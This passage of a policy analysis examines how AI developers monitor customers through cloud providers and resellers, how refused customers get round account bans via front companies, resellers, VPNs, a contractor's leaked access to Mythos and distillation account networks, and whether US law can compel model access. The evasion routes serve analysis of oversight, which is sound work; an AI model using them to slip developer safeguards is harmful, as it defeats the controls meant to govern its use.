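Large customers can also arrange for less monitoring. Google exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from prompt logging under its standard monitoring of its own models, but customers who accepted the online terms are not exempt by default. Microsoft lets "managed customers" apply to modify abuse monitoring for the models it runs itself, including OpenAI's. Government agencies tend to negotiate their contracts, so they may well be among the customers whose traffic cloud providers examine least.

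To get an exemption from data retention for an Anthropic or OpenAI model, a customer has to make itself known to the developer. AWS decides on zero retention account by account in coordination with the developer, and Google requires the developer's approval. Anthropic would at least learn that an organisation wanted to use its newest model without any logs.

Anthropic has also been working on a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which the customer keeps the logs in its own storage under its own encryption keys and Anthropic runs the detection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the security chief of the US bank Wells Fargo, who approves of this split. Anthropic plans to support the programme on all three clouds. For now, the programme makes some customers less visible, because AWS gives eligible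 ones zero retention for Fable until December 31, 2026. After that, AWS will keep their traffic for automated checks, as it does for other customers.

The scheme could give a developer useful warnings without revealing a customer's secrets. How well it works against a government that wanted to break the terms would depend on details the customer could influence, such as whether the customer can switch off the detection or stop warnings from reaching the developer. Neither is much of a concern with a bank that wants to comply.

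### Terms passed down a chain

Anthropic's contract terms apply even to customers whose prompts it never sees. Anyone who buys Claude through Foundry agrees to Anthropic's terms of use. Google applies Anthropic's commercial terms, or any other agreement the customer has with Anthropic, and enforces them through its own monitoring. AWS may suspend a customer for breaking a developer's terms. When a US agency buys through the reseller Carahsoft, the order includes Anthropic's data processing addendum. The one adjustment is that a federal body has to comply only with federal law in meeting its obligations under the addendum.

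The official with the case files has probably never seen Anthropic's terms, which the contractor accepted when it signed up for Claude. Her agency is bound by its own contract with the contractor. If the contractor copied Anthropic's restrictions into that contract (lawyers call this "flowing down" the terms), it can hold the agency to them. Otherwise, the agency might use the application for something Anthropic forbids without breaking any promise. Anthropic's complaint would ordinarily be against the contractor, which may not have known about the forbidden use either.

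A developer that suspects such a breach can ask the company serving its model, but asking can damage the developer's relationship with the government. Albergotti reports that Anthropic and Palantir discussed the raid in Venezuela during a regular check-in. A Palantir executive came away believing that Anthropic disapproved of the operation, which Anthropic denies, and reported this to the Pentagon. People briefed on the matter told Albergotti that the exchange caused the rupture between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A contractor that depends on government business has little reason to help a supplier police the government, and Palantir says that on principle it does not try to control what the US government does with its technology.

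A developer learns more when a contractor volunteers its plans than when the developer has to ask. In 2025 Anthropic turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement because it would not make an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic knew about these plans because the contractors had told it. A contractor that expected a refusal could have said nothing, and if it used the model through Bedrock, it could reasonably have hoped that nobody would notice.

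An audit requires records to inspect and a contract that permits the audit. When AWS serves a Claude model with zero retention, it has no stored text to hand over. The best evidence would be the contractor's own logs, if it kept any.

AWS needs less proof to suspend a customer. When its detection finds a possible violation, AWS emails the account's address to ask about it, and it may cut off a customer that doesn't reply or comply. In the example, the email goes to the contractor. If the contractor can't satisfy AWS and loses access, every other agency that uses the same application loses access too, even if it did nothing wrong. Military planners told Albergotti that they worried about relying on a contractor and then finding, during an operation, that a supplier's terms ruled out the product. That fear makes more sense on a commercial cloud than on the Pentagon's classified networks, where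 Anthropic could not reach the model.

A developer can also sue the contractor for breach of contract. A lawsuit could force the contractor to produce documents it would not volunteer, but the developer needs some grounds for suspicion before it files, and the suspected use may end before the case does.

### OpenAI and Cursor

In 2026, OpenAI came close to cutting off Cursor, a programming tool that offers its users models from several developers. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, completed its purchase of Cursor in mid-August, and on August 28 OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12. Until then, Cursor would keep the OpenAI models it had but get no new ones, such as the forthcoming Astra.

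In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI praised Cursor's team and did not accuse Cursor of anything, but blamed its new owner. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both companies, and OpenAI wrote that it "cannot be confident" SpaceX would follow the rules in future.

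OpenAI could act on this suspicion without catching anyone misusing a model, because its contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. Such a clause is useful to a developer that can see little of how its model is used, since a sale is public, unlike most forbidden prompts. But it only helps if the developer is worried about a new owner. It wouldn't apply if a contractor took on a government customer the developer objected to while keeping the same owner.

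The cut-off would also have been incomplete. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that programmers could have kept using supported OpenAI models inside Cursor with their own API keys, the codes that identify a paying account. OpenAI might not have minded, because each programmer would then have been a direct customer it could identify and suspend without affecting the others.

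On November 12, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX under which Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and gets the newer GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the deal includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, and improvements to OpenAI's own safeguards. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, and the protections remain vague.

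It is therefore hard to say whether the threat worked. OpenAI may have used it to win contract terms and safeguards that let it see more of what happens inside Grok Build, or it may have decided that it needed to keep the business. TechCrunch's guesses, relayed by Clubic, include OpenAI's wish for more revenue before it goes public and SpaceX's wish to keep OpenAI's models in a product it bought for $60 billion. Both explanations could be right. A developer that sells through a popular intermediary also needs that intermediary's customers, so cutting it off is much less attractive than it appears from the contract.

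### Contractors looking for Claude

When the Department of War ordered Anthropic's products out of its supply chain, its contractors had to find out where they were using Claude. In principle, this should be quick, because a company should know what it pays for and its cloud account should list the models it calls.

The order covered more than products with Claude built in. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology trade groups filed in the Washington case, explains that a contractor had to ask whether Claude was "touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract". Companies had used Claude to write code, test their products' security and look for vulnerabilities. Once Claude's code is part of a larger program, the contractor often can't tell which lines Claude wrote, and it can't cleanly remove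 them.

The point about code is easy to believe, even though the trade groups had sided with Anthropic and wanted the burden to look heavy. A live connection to Claude leaves traces in bills, access keys and network logs, but a function that a programmer pasted from Claude a year ago leaves none unless the programmer made a note of it.

Subcontracting makes a model's use harder to trace. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) notes that software companies build on one another's products, so the end user of an application may not realise that it relies on Anthropic. To find out, the prime contractor would have to ask its suppliers, who would have to ask theirs. Anthropic might know that a software firm had an account, or on Foundry how much the firm used, but not which of the firm's products ended up at an air base.

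The department relied on the contractors to search their own systems and report what they found, even though the US military has far more power over its contractors than a software supplier has. In a memo of July 9, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems, report it through an online form by August 1 and remove it by September 1.

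The laboratory had set its date early to leave time for paperwork. By then, the deadline for the whole department was September 29, because its chief information officer had issued a second, almost identical memo on April 2 that restarted the 180 days. The Pentagon's announcement on October 5 that it had stopped using Claude therefore came about a week late. Under her first memo, it would have been about a month late.

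The contractors often had less time than the department gave itself. The trade groups said that officials were pressing members to begin replacing Claude within days or weeks, and that the work would in some instances take at least six months of development. They also listed questions that were still unanswered in April, such as whether Hegseth's wider ban on commercial dealings covered code that Claude had already written for a product sold to ordinary customers.

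## Can a refused customer get access under another name?

Anthropic knew the Pentagon and many of its contractors as customers, even when it could not see what they did with Claude. An organization that a developer has refused must first pose as a customer the developer would accept. Chinese companies have done this with Claude on a large scale. There is less evidence about governments, and most of it concerns individuals who seem to work for them.

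### Affiliates and front companies

An excluded company can have an affiliate sign up in its place, typically a subsidiary in another country. Anthropic's terms already barred use from certain regions, including China, but companies based there kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore extended the ban to any organisation controlled from such a region through ownership, wherever it operates, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. If a Shanghai company owns a holding company in Dubai, which in turn owns a software firm in Singapore, the ban covers the Singapore firm. According to The Decoder, the ban also covers customers who use Claude through a cloud service.

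An ownership rule works best against companies that publish who owns them. A front company exists to hide its real owner, so its registered owner may be a private person with no visible tie to anyone Anthropic excludes. The company would still break the rule if someone in an unsupported region controlled it, but its papers wouldn't show that control.

Some ordinary subsidiaries also got past the rule. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* relays the Financial Times' findings from July 2026. Ant Financial reportedly gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, which they used through virtual private networks (VPNs, services that make a user appear to connect from somewhere else). Other companies used foreign subsidiaries to get access on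 cloud platforms, including Microsoft's Azure. All of this broke Anthropic's terms of service but reportedly not US or Chinese law, so it was left to Anthropic and its partners to find and close the accounts.

### Resellers

An unauthorised reseller opens accounts in places where the developer offers its service and sells the use of them to people elsewhere. The developer sees the reseller's accounts but not the buyers. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* relays a claim in The Chosun, a South Korean newspaper, that tens of thousands of such businesses operate in China, though that number is a rough estimate at best. The Chosun also describes resellers who set up shell companies abroad, including in the United States, and use them to get business contracts with Anthropic or AWS, so that the contract is in neither the buyer's name nor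 the reseller's.

Buying through a reseller suits a programmer better than a government agency. The reseller could keep or sell a copy of every request, and the buyer can't easily tell whether the answers come from the advertised model. An agency with secrets would presumably rather buy access through its own front company.

Anthropic has since explicitly banned these practices. *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the usage policy that took effect on November 12 forbids customers from reselling subscriptions through outside proxies, misdescribing a product's end users, or using stolen data or false payment details to get paid features. The new clauses give Anthropic a clearer reason to close accounts that break these rules, but they don't give it a new way to detect them.

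### Mythos and a contractor's access

A user can also borrow or steal a genuine customer's login. Checks at sign-up don't prevent this, because the developer has already checked and approved the account's rightful owner.

Something close to this seems to have happened with Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. Anthropic had shared it with a small group of partners, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. About two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a handful of other people had been using it since its launch. According to Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach*, they belonged to a channel on Discord, a chat service, and wanted to learn about unreleased AI models.

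Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member of the group worked as a third-party contractor for Anthropic. The group combined that person's access with information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from the AI training start-up Mercor, and guessed where the model was. The group hadn't used Mythos for cyberattacks and still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

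Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Hackread adds that there was no evidence of any effect on Anthropic's core systems. The details of the method therefore rest on Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic's statement also does not make clear whether the company had noticed anything before it received the report.

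None of these accounts connects the group to a government. But if Bloomberg is right, a few enthusiasts gained access within days to a model that Anthropic had withheld from almost everyone. An intelligence service could try to recruit the same kind of contractor and would have more reason to keep quiet afterwards.

### The account networks of 2026

The largest documented cases involve companies that wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

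Anthropic says such companies get access through commercial proxy services, which resell it on a large scale. These services spread their traffic across Anthropic's own platform and third-party cloud platforms, and they replace each account that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the harvesting with requests from unrelated customers.

The disclosure didn't end the practice. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports on a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known campaign yet, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. Alibaba has denied wrongdoing, according to SoylentNews.

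By the letter's figures, each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day. A programmer could easily send that many in a morning. The load may have been uneven, but the average account need not have looked busy.

These numbers all come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and uses the cases to argue for export controls. It did not publish the logs behind its February disclosure. The press has also described large reseller networks from the buyers' side, so their existence is easy to believe. The attribution to particular companies depends much more on Anthropic's word. Even if every attribution is right, the customers behind these accounts were companies, not governments.

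### How a developer finds a hidden customer

The first step is to check who the customer is. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks that it is introducing for "a few use cases". An individual shows a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who signs up for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks establish that the person is real and give the developer a company to look up, but they don't show who is giving the person instructions. To find out, the developer has to trace the company's ownership through each parent company, which it can't do if a country doesn't publish who owns its companies or if a nominee has signed for someone else.

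The developer can also compare the country of a user's payment card with the location of their internet connection, and both with the hours they work. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic monitors the time zones set on users' computers. A mismatch suggests that the user may be hiding their location, but a business trip can also cause one.

The developer then looks for links between accounts. Anthropic noticed that the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods, behaved identically and sent their requests in coordinated bursts. A shared card doesn't reveal who is paying, but it lets the developer treat many accounts as one customer and use a mistake made on any one account as evidence against all of them.

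The content and timing of the requests can also be revealing. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its insights on real data. Anyone might send that prompt, but when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill, somebody is probably collecting training data. As for timing, when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

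The evidence described so far can show that a group of accounts belongs together and breaks the rules, but identifying who runs them takes outside evidence. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata (technical details sent with each request), matched Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with its public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

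A developer can take all these steps only on a service where it sees the traffic. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS would have to notice any pattern in the prompts.

### Which signals point to a government?

Most of these signals show that an account is unusual or that its user is probably in a certain country. Few distinguish a government from a company, a criminal or a student in the same city.

| Signal | What it can show | Does it identify a government? |
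|---|---|---|
| Company register | The legal owner | Yes, if a state body appears as an owner; a front company's papers won't show one |
| Identity document | That a real person opened the account | Rarely, because it doesn't name the person's employer |
| Shared payment method | That several accounts have the same payer | Only if the payer is a known state body |
| VPN, time zone, working hours | The user's probable location | No |
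| High volume, repeated prompts | Automation or coordination | No |
| Metadata that matches a named person | Who is sending the requests | Yes, if that person's employer is known |
| Internal documents in the prompts | What the user works on, and for whom | Often, though the user may be lying or boasting |

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, and the model refused. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked the model to polish it. Other reports from the same user described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. OpenAI then found posts online that matched some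 of what the user had described, including a hashtag from the campaign.

The user in effect handed over the office paperwork, and others have been similarly careless. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two clusters of accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI banned. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) says that users of accounts the company investigated had asked ChatGPT to edit work reports that revealed how the operation protected itself.

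Without such documents, OpenAI says much less about who the user is. In one case from the February report, a few accounts drafted emails to American officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong company, Nimbus Hub Consulting. The users wrote in the simplified characters typical of mainland China, mostly during mainland office hours, and connected through VPNs. OpenAI concluded that they were probably in China and likened their emails to recruitment attempts by foreign intelligence services, but did not attribute them to any government body. The company's name was a front to hide the senders from the emails' intended recipients. OpenAI doesn't say that anyone opened the ChatGPT accounts in that name.

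Even a prompt that mentions a government client doesn't prove that a government commissioned the work, because a contractor hoping for a sale might write the same prompt as a supplier with a signed contract. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, "likely connected to a government entity", who wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning of travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. Another user was preparing promotional material for a social media monitoring tool, supposedly for a government client. OpenAI couldn't confirm that any Chinese government body had used either system.

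OpenAI thought the activity in its 2025 study looked like individuals using ChatGPT rather than large-scale adoption by institutions. However, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms have used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

These cases are a skewed sample, because a developer can far more easily detect an official who pastes in a report about harassing dissidents than one who uses a front company's account to summarise trade statistics. We therefore can't tell from the public record how many governments use a model that its developer has refused them.

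### Two hundred accounts in a million

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, and 200 of them secretly serve an excluded organization. The developer's detector catches 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest accounts.

Correct flags: 0.9 × 200 = 180

False flags: 0.001 × 999,800 ≈ 1,000

Share of flags that are correct: 180 / 1,180 ≈ 15%

The detector wrongly flags only one honest account in a thousand, yet about 85% of the accounts it flags are honest, because honest accounts outnumber the others by about 5,000 to one. Catching all 200 of the others would raise the share of correct flags only from about 15% to 17%. Cutting false flags by a factor of ten would instead raise that share to 64%.

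A second check can do more, even if it isn't very accurate. Suppose the developer investigates who owns the 1,180 flagged accounts, correctly confirming 90% of those held by refused customers and wrongly confirming 5% of the honest ones.

Correct flags left: 0.9 × 180 = 162

False flags left: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

Share of flags that are correct: 162 / 212 ≈ 76%

The price is that 38 of the 200 accounts now escape, where the first detector alone missed 20.

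This result depends on the two checks being independent, meaning that an honest account that fails the first is no more likely than other honest accounts to fail the second. If the first check looks for VPNs and the second for odd time zones, an honest engineer who travels a lot may fail both for the same reason. If half of the 1,000 wrongly flagged accounts also failed the second check, 500 would remain, and only about 24% of the flags would be correct. A check of request patterns therefore works better with a check of company ownership than with a second check of the requests.

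The size of the hidden group matters just as much. If the excluded body held 24,000 of the million accounts, about as many as in Anthropic's February disclosure, the same detector's flags would be right 96% of the time without a second check. Harvesting training data takes millions of requests, so it tends to produce large networks of accounts with repetitive activity. A ministry that wants help with its documents might need only a dozen accounts, and their activity would look like that of any other office.

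The developer's response to a flag should depend on these odds. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user it only suspects of a violation. If the developer in the example cut off all 1,180 flagged accounts, it would lose five or six honest customers for each real target. Asking for identification first is gentler, and Anthropic reportedly does this with accounts it finds suspicious. But a front company's director can have a genuine passport, so an identity check could clear most of the 180 real targets along with the 1,000 honest customers.

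### Arguments against stricter identity checks

Identity checks reduce privacy, mostly for people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who wants help with a medical question or a political essay may not want their account linked to their passport and a photo of their face. Anthropic says that Persona, an outside verification company, holds the documents, and that Anthropic doesn't train its models on them and collects only the minimum it needs. But Anthropic can view the records through Persona's platform and will disclose them where a valid legal process requires it, so a dissident whose own government might make such a demand has reason to hesitate.

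Hidden checks raise the same worry more sharply. SoylentNews reports that a Reddit user found Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, collecting data about users' systems and proxies. The tool allegedly encoded this data in tiny changes to the date format and punctuation of the text it sent to Anthropic. The user called this "a fundamental violation of user trust". Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, described it as an experiment, begun in March 2026, against unauthorised resellers and distillation. He said the team had already meant to remove the code, and it did so on July 1, the day after the Reddit post. Secrecy makes such a check harder to evade until a user finds it, but the damage to trust is likely to last longer.

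Stricter checks also exclude legitimate users. Anthropic accepts neither digital IDs nor temporary paper ones, which will shut out some people who have no other ID. It lets people try several times, and offers one form for those who still fail and another for appealing bans. The ownership rule is blunter, since it excludes a Chinese-owned company whatever that company does with Claude. Anthropic defends the rule by arguing that the law in countries like China can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer. That argument is reasonable for companies but much weaker for a student in Shanghai who wants help with code.

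A refused user can also switch to another model. Alibaba reportedly told its employees to uninstall Anthropic's products and use Qoder, its own programming tool. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, and the user's reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen models running on the operation's own machines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that the groups the company disrupted were increasingly using several models.

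Developers respond partly by sharing what they find. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities, and OpenAI publishes its cases so that others can recognise the same behaviour. Sharing can't stop someone from running a model on their own machines, but a user who switches models can end up with a worse one. The Chosun reports that Chinese engineers and scholars prefer Claude to domestic models for writing code, and people would hardly pay brokers for it if the alternatives were as good. The difference in quality probably matters much less to someone who needs a few hundred social media posts.

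A ban also stops the developer from seeing what the user does next. The user behind the Takaichi campaign still had an account after the model's refusal and brought the status report back to ChatGPT, which is how OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead. After the ban, any further reports would have gone to a model whose use OpenAI couldn't see.

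## Can a government compel access or override the licence?

A government that a developer has refused may be able to use the law to make the developer supply the model, instead of using a false name to get access. US law offers several ways to try. Depending on which it uses, the government might get continued service, a copy of the weights, a retrained model, or only protection from a lawsuit over a copy it already has.

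### The Defense Production Act

On February 24, Hegseth threatened, among other things, to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials spoke of using the software even if Anthropic did not agree. Some experts said this would be unprecedented, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*.

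The government had previously applied the Act to AI only to gather information. Under President Biden, it used Title VII to make AI companies report on their training, safety tests and weights. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, which gives the president two much stronger powers.

The first is the priority order, in which an agency puts a rating on its contract and the supplier must then perform that contract before any unrated or lower-rated work, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains. Agencies regularly use priority orders, including when they buy software. A developer that ran short of chips would have to answer the government's requests before anyone else's. The government would get faster access to the same Claude as other customers, under the same usage policy. It would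 gain very little on a classified network, because Anthropic doesn't run the servers there.

The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, and redirected vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has documented how rarely any administration has used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are largely untested. Even so, the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule due for publication on December 4, sets up procedures for both priority and allocation orders for energy.

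What the government could get from Anthropic depends largely on whether Anthropic already supplies it.

| Demand | Does Anthropic already supply it? | The government's legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude as sold, ahead of other customers | Yes | Strong |
| Another copy of Claude Gov, with the usage policy | Yes, before the ban | Fairly strong |
| Claude without the two restrictions | Disputed | Uncertain |
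| Claude retrained to drop its refusals | Probably not | Weak |

Rozenshtein doesn't discuss another copy of Claude Gov, but his distinction between existing and new products suggests the answer given here.

### Is Claude without its restrictions a new product?

Lawyers disagree about whether the government can order something that a company doesn't make. Baker notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe it can, but he thinks the Act's text doesn't go that far and that such a power "ought to be clearly stated in the law". The regulations partly support him, since they let a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A developer that rejected another agency's order on this ground would therefore depend on the Commerce Department not to overrule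 it.

Under the major questions doctrine, courts are also sceptical when an agency claims a vast power from vague wording. The Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The doctrine would probably help Anthropic less here than under most laws, because Congress clearly meant the Act to allow some compulsion.

The government could argue that it wants the same Claude, with the same weights and abilities, on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the usage policy is part of what it sells, and that it has never offered a model without one. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, didn't consider either argument "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

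The US District Court for the Northern District of California later found that the usage policy was purely contractual, which somewhat strengthens the government's argument. Dropping the two restrictions wouldn't change the model's weights, so unrestricted Claude looks like the same product.

Anthropic could still object based on its terms. A company may reject a rated order from a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Both restrictions seem to qualify, because Anthropic had kept them in its military policy from the start. The government could reply that Anthropic treats its terms as negotiable, because it had loosened much of the rest of that policy for the military.

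### Forced retraining

The government would have more trouble defending an order to train the refusals out of Claude, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the Act counts the development of critical technology as a "service", and that retraining Claude is such development.

The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. In one of the cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused because the government wanted authority that "Congress chose not to confer". The Defense Production Act would give the government a firmer basis, since it expressly authorises compulsion. Rozenshtein thinks courts might still be unwilling to make a company build something fundamentally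 at odds with its own product.

Anthropic could also argue that training a model involves editorial choices, so an order to remove the model's guardrails would compel the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic curation of content as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle extends. It is unclear whether it covers training a model.

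Hegseth may not have needed a retrained model, since the obstacle he complained about was a contract term. A retraining order would also have to be carried out by the engineers who objected to it. A judge could see whether Anthropic had delivered a new model, but would probably struggle to tell whether a disappointing one was the result of poor effort or a difficult task.

### Taking the weights

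The original Defense Production Act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president who wanted Anthropic's model weights would now need a compelled contract or an allocation order. Anthropic could argue that the weights are an item it doesn't supply, since most of its customers buy hosted access. That would be harder to argue for the classified network, where it already delivers whole models.

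The same question arises when a government wants a model the developer is withholding. A model still in training is fairly clearly not on sale. Mythos is less clear, because Anthropic supplied it to some partners.

The president may also have to make a formal finding before he uses Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. These conditions fit aluminium better than an AI model, which anyone with the file can copy at almost no cost, though the chips that run it may be scarce. Hegseth had also made such a finding harder to defend by telling Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from". But the requirement seems to be about rationing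 a whole market, and a court might not apply it to an order for a single military customer.

A developer would know about an order addressed to it. The Act carries criminal penalties, so Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days, but the government might have access in the meantime.

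Congress has to renew the Act regularly. Most of its powers lapsed for some weeks in autumn 2025, and they were due to expire again on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moved that date to December 11. The bill became law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

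A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 2031 and narrow Title I. The president could then use priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit is looser than it sounds, because the president declares national emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but as of August the Senate had no companion bill.

### Using a copy and paying for it later

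Under Section 1498 of Title 28 of the US Code, if the United States uses a patented invention or a copyrighted work without permission, the owner can sue it for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims but can't get an injunction to stop the use. This is useful to the government if it already has a copy of the model.

Contractors working for the government are also protected. The law firm Wiley's *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* (2026) traces this protection to the First World War. In 1918, the Supreme Court held that existing law didn't protect a company building warships to the Navy's detailed specifications, and Congress amended the law within months.

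In a recent case, two inventors with a patent on a rotary-wing drone sued AeroVironment, the subcontractor that built NASA's Mars helicopter, Ingenuity. The government had authorised contractors at every level to use any patented invention, so section 1498 protected AeroVironment.

Suppose Anthropic had ended its licence in March 2026 and Palantir had kept running Claude Gov on the department's instructions. (Neither company did so.) If this infringed Anthropic's copyright, Anthropic couldn't sue Palantir for the infringement in an ordinary district court. It could claim compensation from the government while the model kept running.

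Palantir would have to show that it was acting for the government and with its authorisation or consent. A standard contract clause gives that consent for patents. No equivalent exists for copyright, so a contractor usually has to rely on consent implied by the contracting officer's directions. A contractor that kept Claude merely for convenience might not qualify. In a patent case, the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, protected a contractor because it could not meet the contract's specifications without the invention.

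Section 1498 probably does not cover everything a developer would complain about. Copyright may not protect weights at all, since an automated process sets the numbers and US copyright law requires a human author. Patents might cover some methods of running a model. But a developer would more naturally treat its weights as a trade secret, because much of their value comes from competitors not having them.

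Section 1498 applies only to patents and copyright, so it would give Palantir no defence if Anthropic sued it for misusing a trade secret or breaking their contract, although other legal doctrines sometimes protect contractors who follow the government's instructions. Suing the United States for breach of contract would probably not stop the government from using the model either, because a company that wins such a suit can ordinarily recover only money.

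Section 1498 does not require anyone to hand over a model, so it does not help a government that has no copy or wants a newer version. The owner also has to find out about the use before it can claim payment, and Anthropic might never find out about use on a closed network.

### Rights written into the contract

A government can avoid most of these arguments by getting the rights it needs before a dispute begins. The Defense Department learned this partly from its aircraft programs. In 2006, Congress's auditors reported that the Army and Air Force lacked rights to technical data they needed to maintain several systems, including the C-17 and F-22. Without such rights, the military tends to depend on the original manufacturer for repairs and upgrades.

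Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the department's August 2025 guide to intellectual property in AI systems. The department wants to be able to modify and upgrade these systems with or without the original developer's help.

Under defence procurement rules, the government's default rights to software depend mainly on who paid for its development. The government can use the software almost without restriction if it paid for all the development, but gets much narrower rights if the contractor paid. Commercial software normally comes with the licence the seller offers the public, unless the two sides negotiate something else. Anthropic sells Claude commercially, so the department's rights presumably came from the licence it negotiated. A right to modify a model is of little practical use unless the contract requires the developer to deliver the weights.

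Contracts under these rules also limit a supplier's ability to stop work. The contractor must "proceed diligently" until any dispute is resolved, even if it believes the government has broken the contract. Trope discusses this duty in connection with Project Maven, for which Google built software to recognise objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees asked Google to cancel the project, but Google refused and probably had no right to cancel. It later declined to seek follow-on contracts.

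For a model, the same duty could entitle the government to service until the contract ends, but not to a renewal. When Palantir holds the contract, the duty falls on Palantir, which can supply a new version only if Anthropic provides one. The developer would know about the duty, either from its own contract or because Palantir would have good reason to mention it.

### "Any lawful use"

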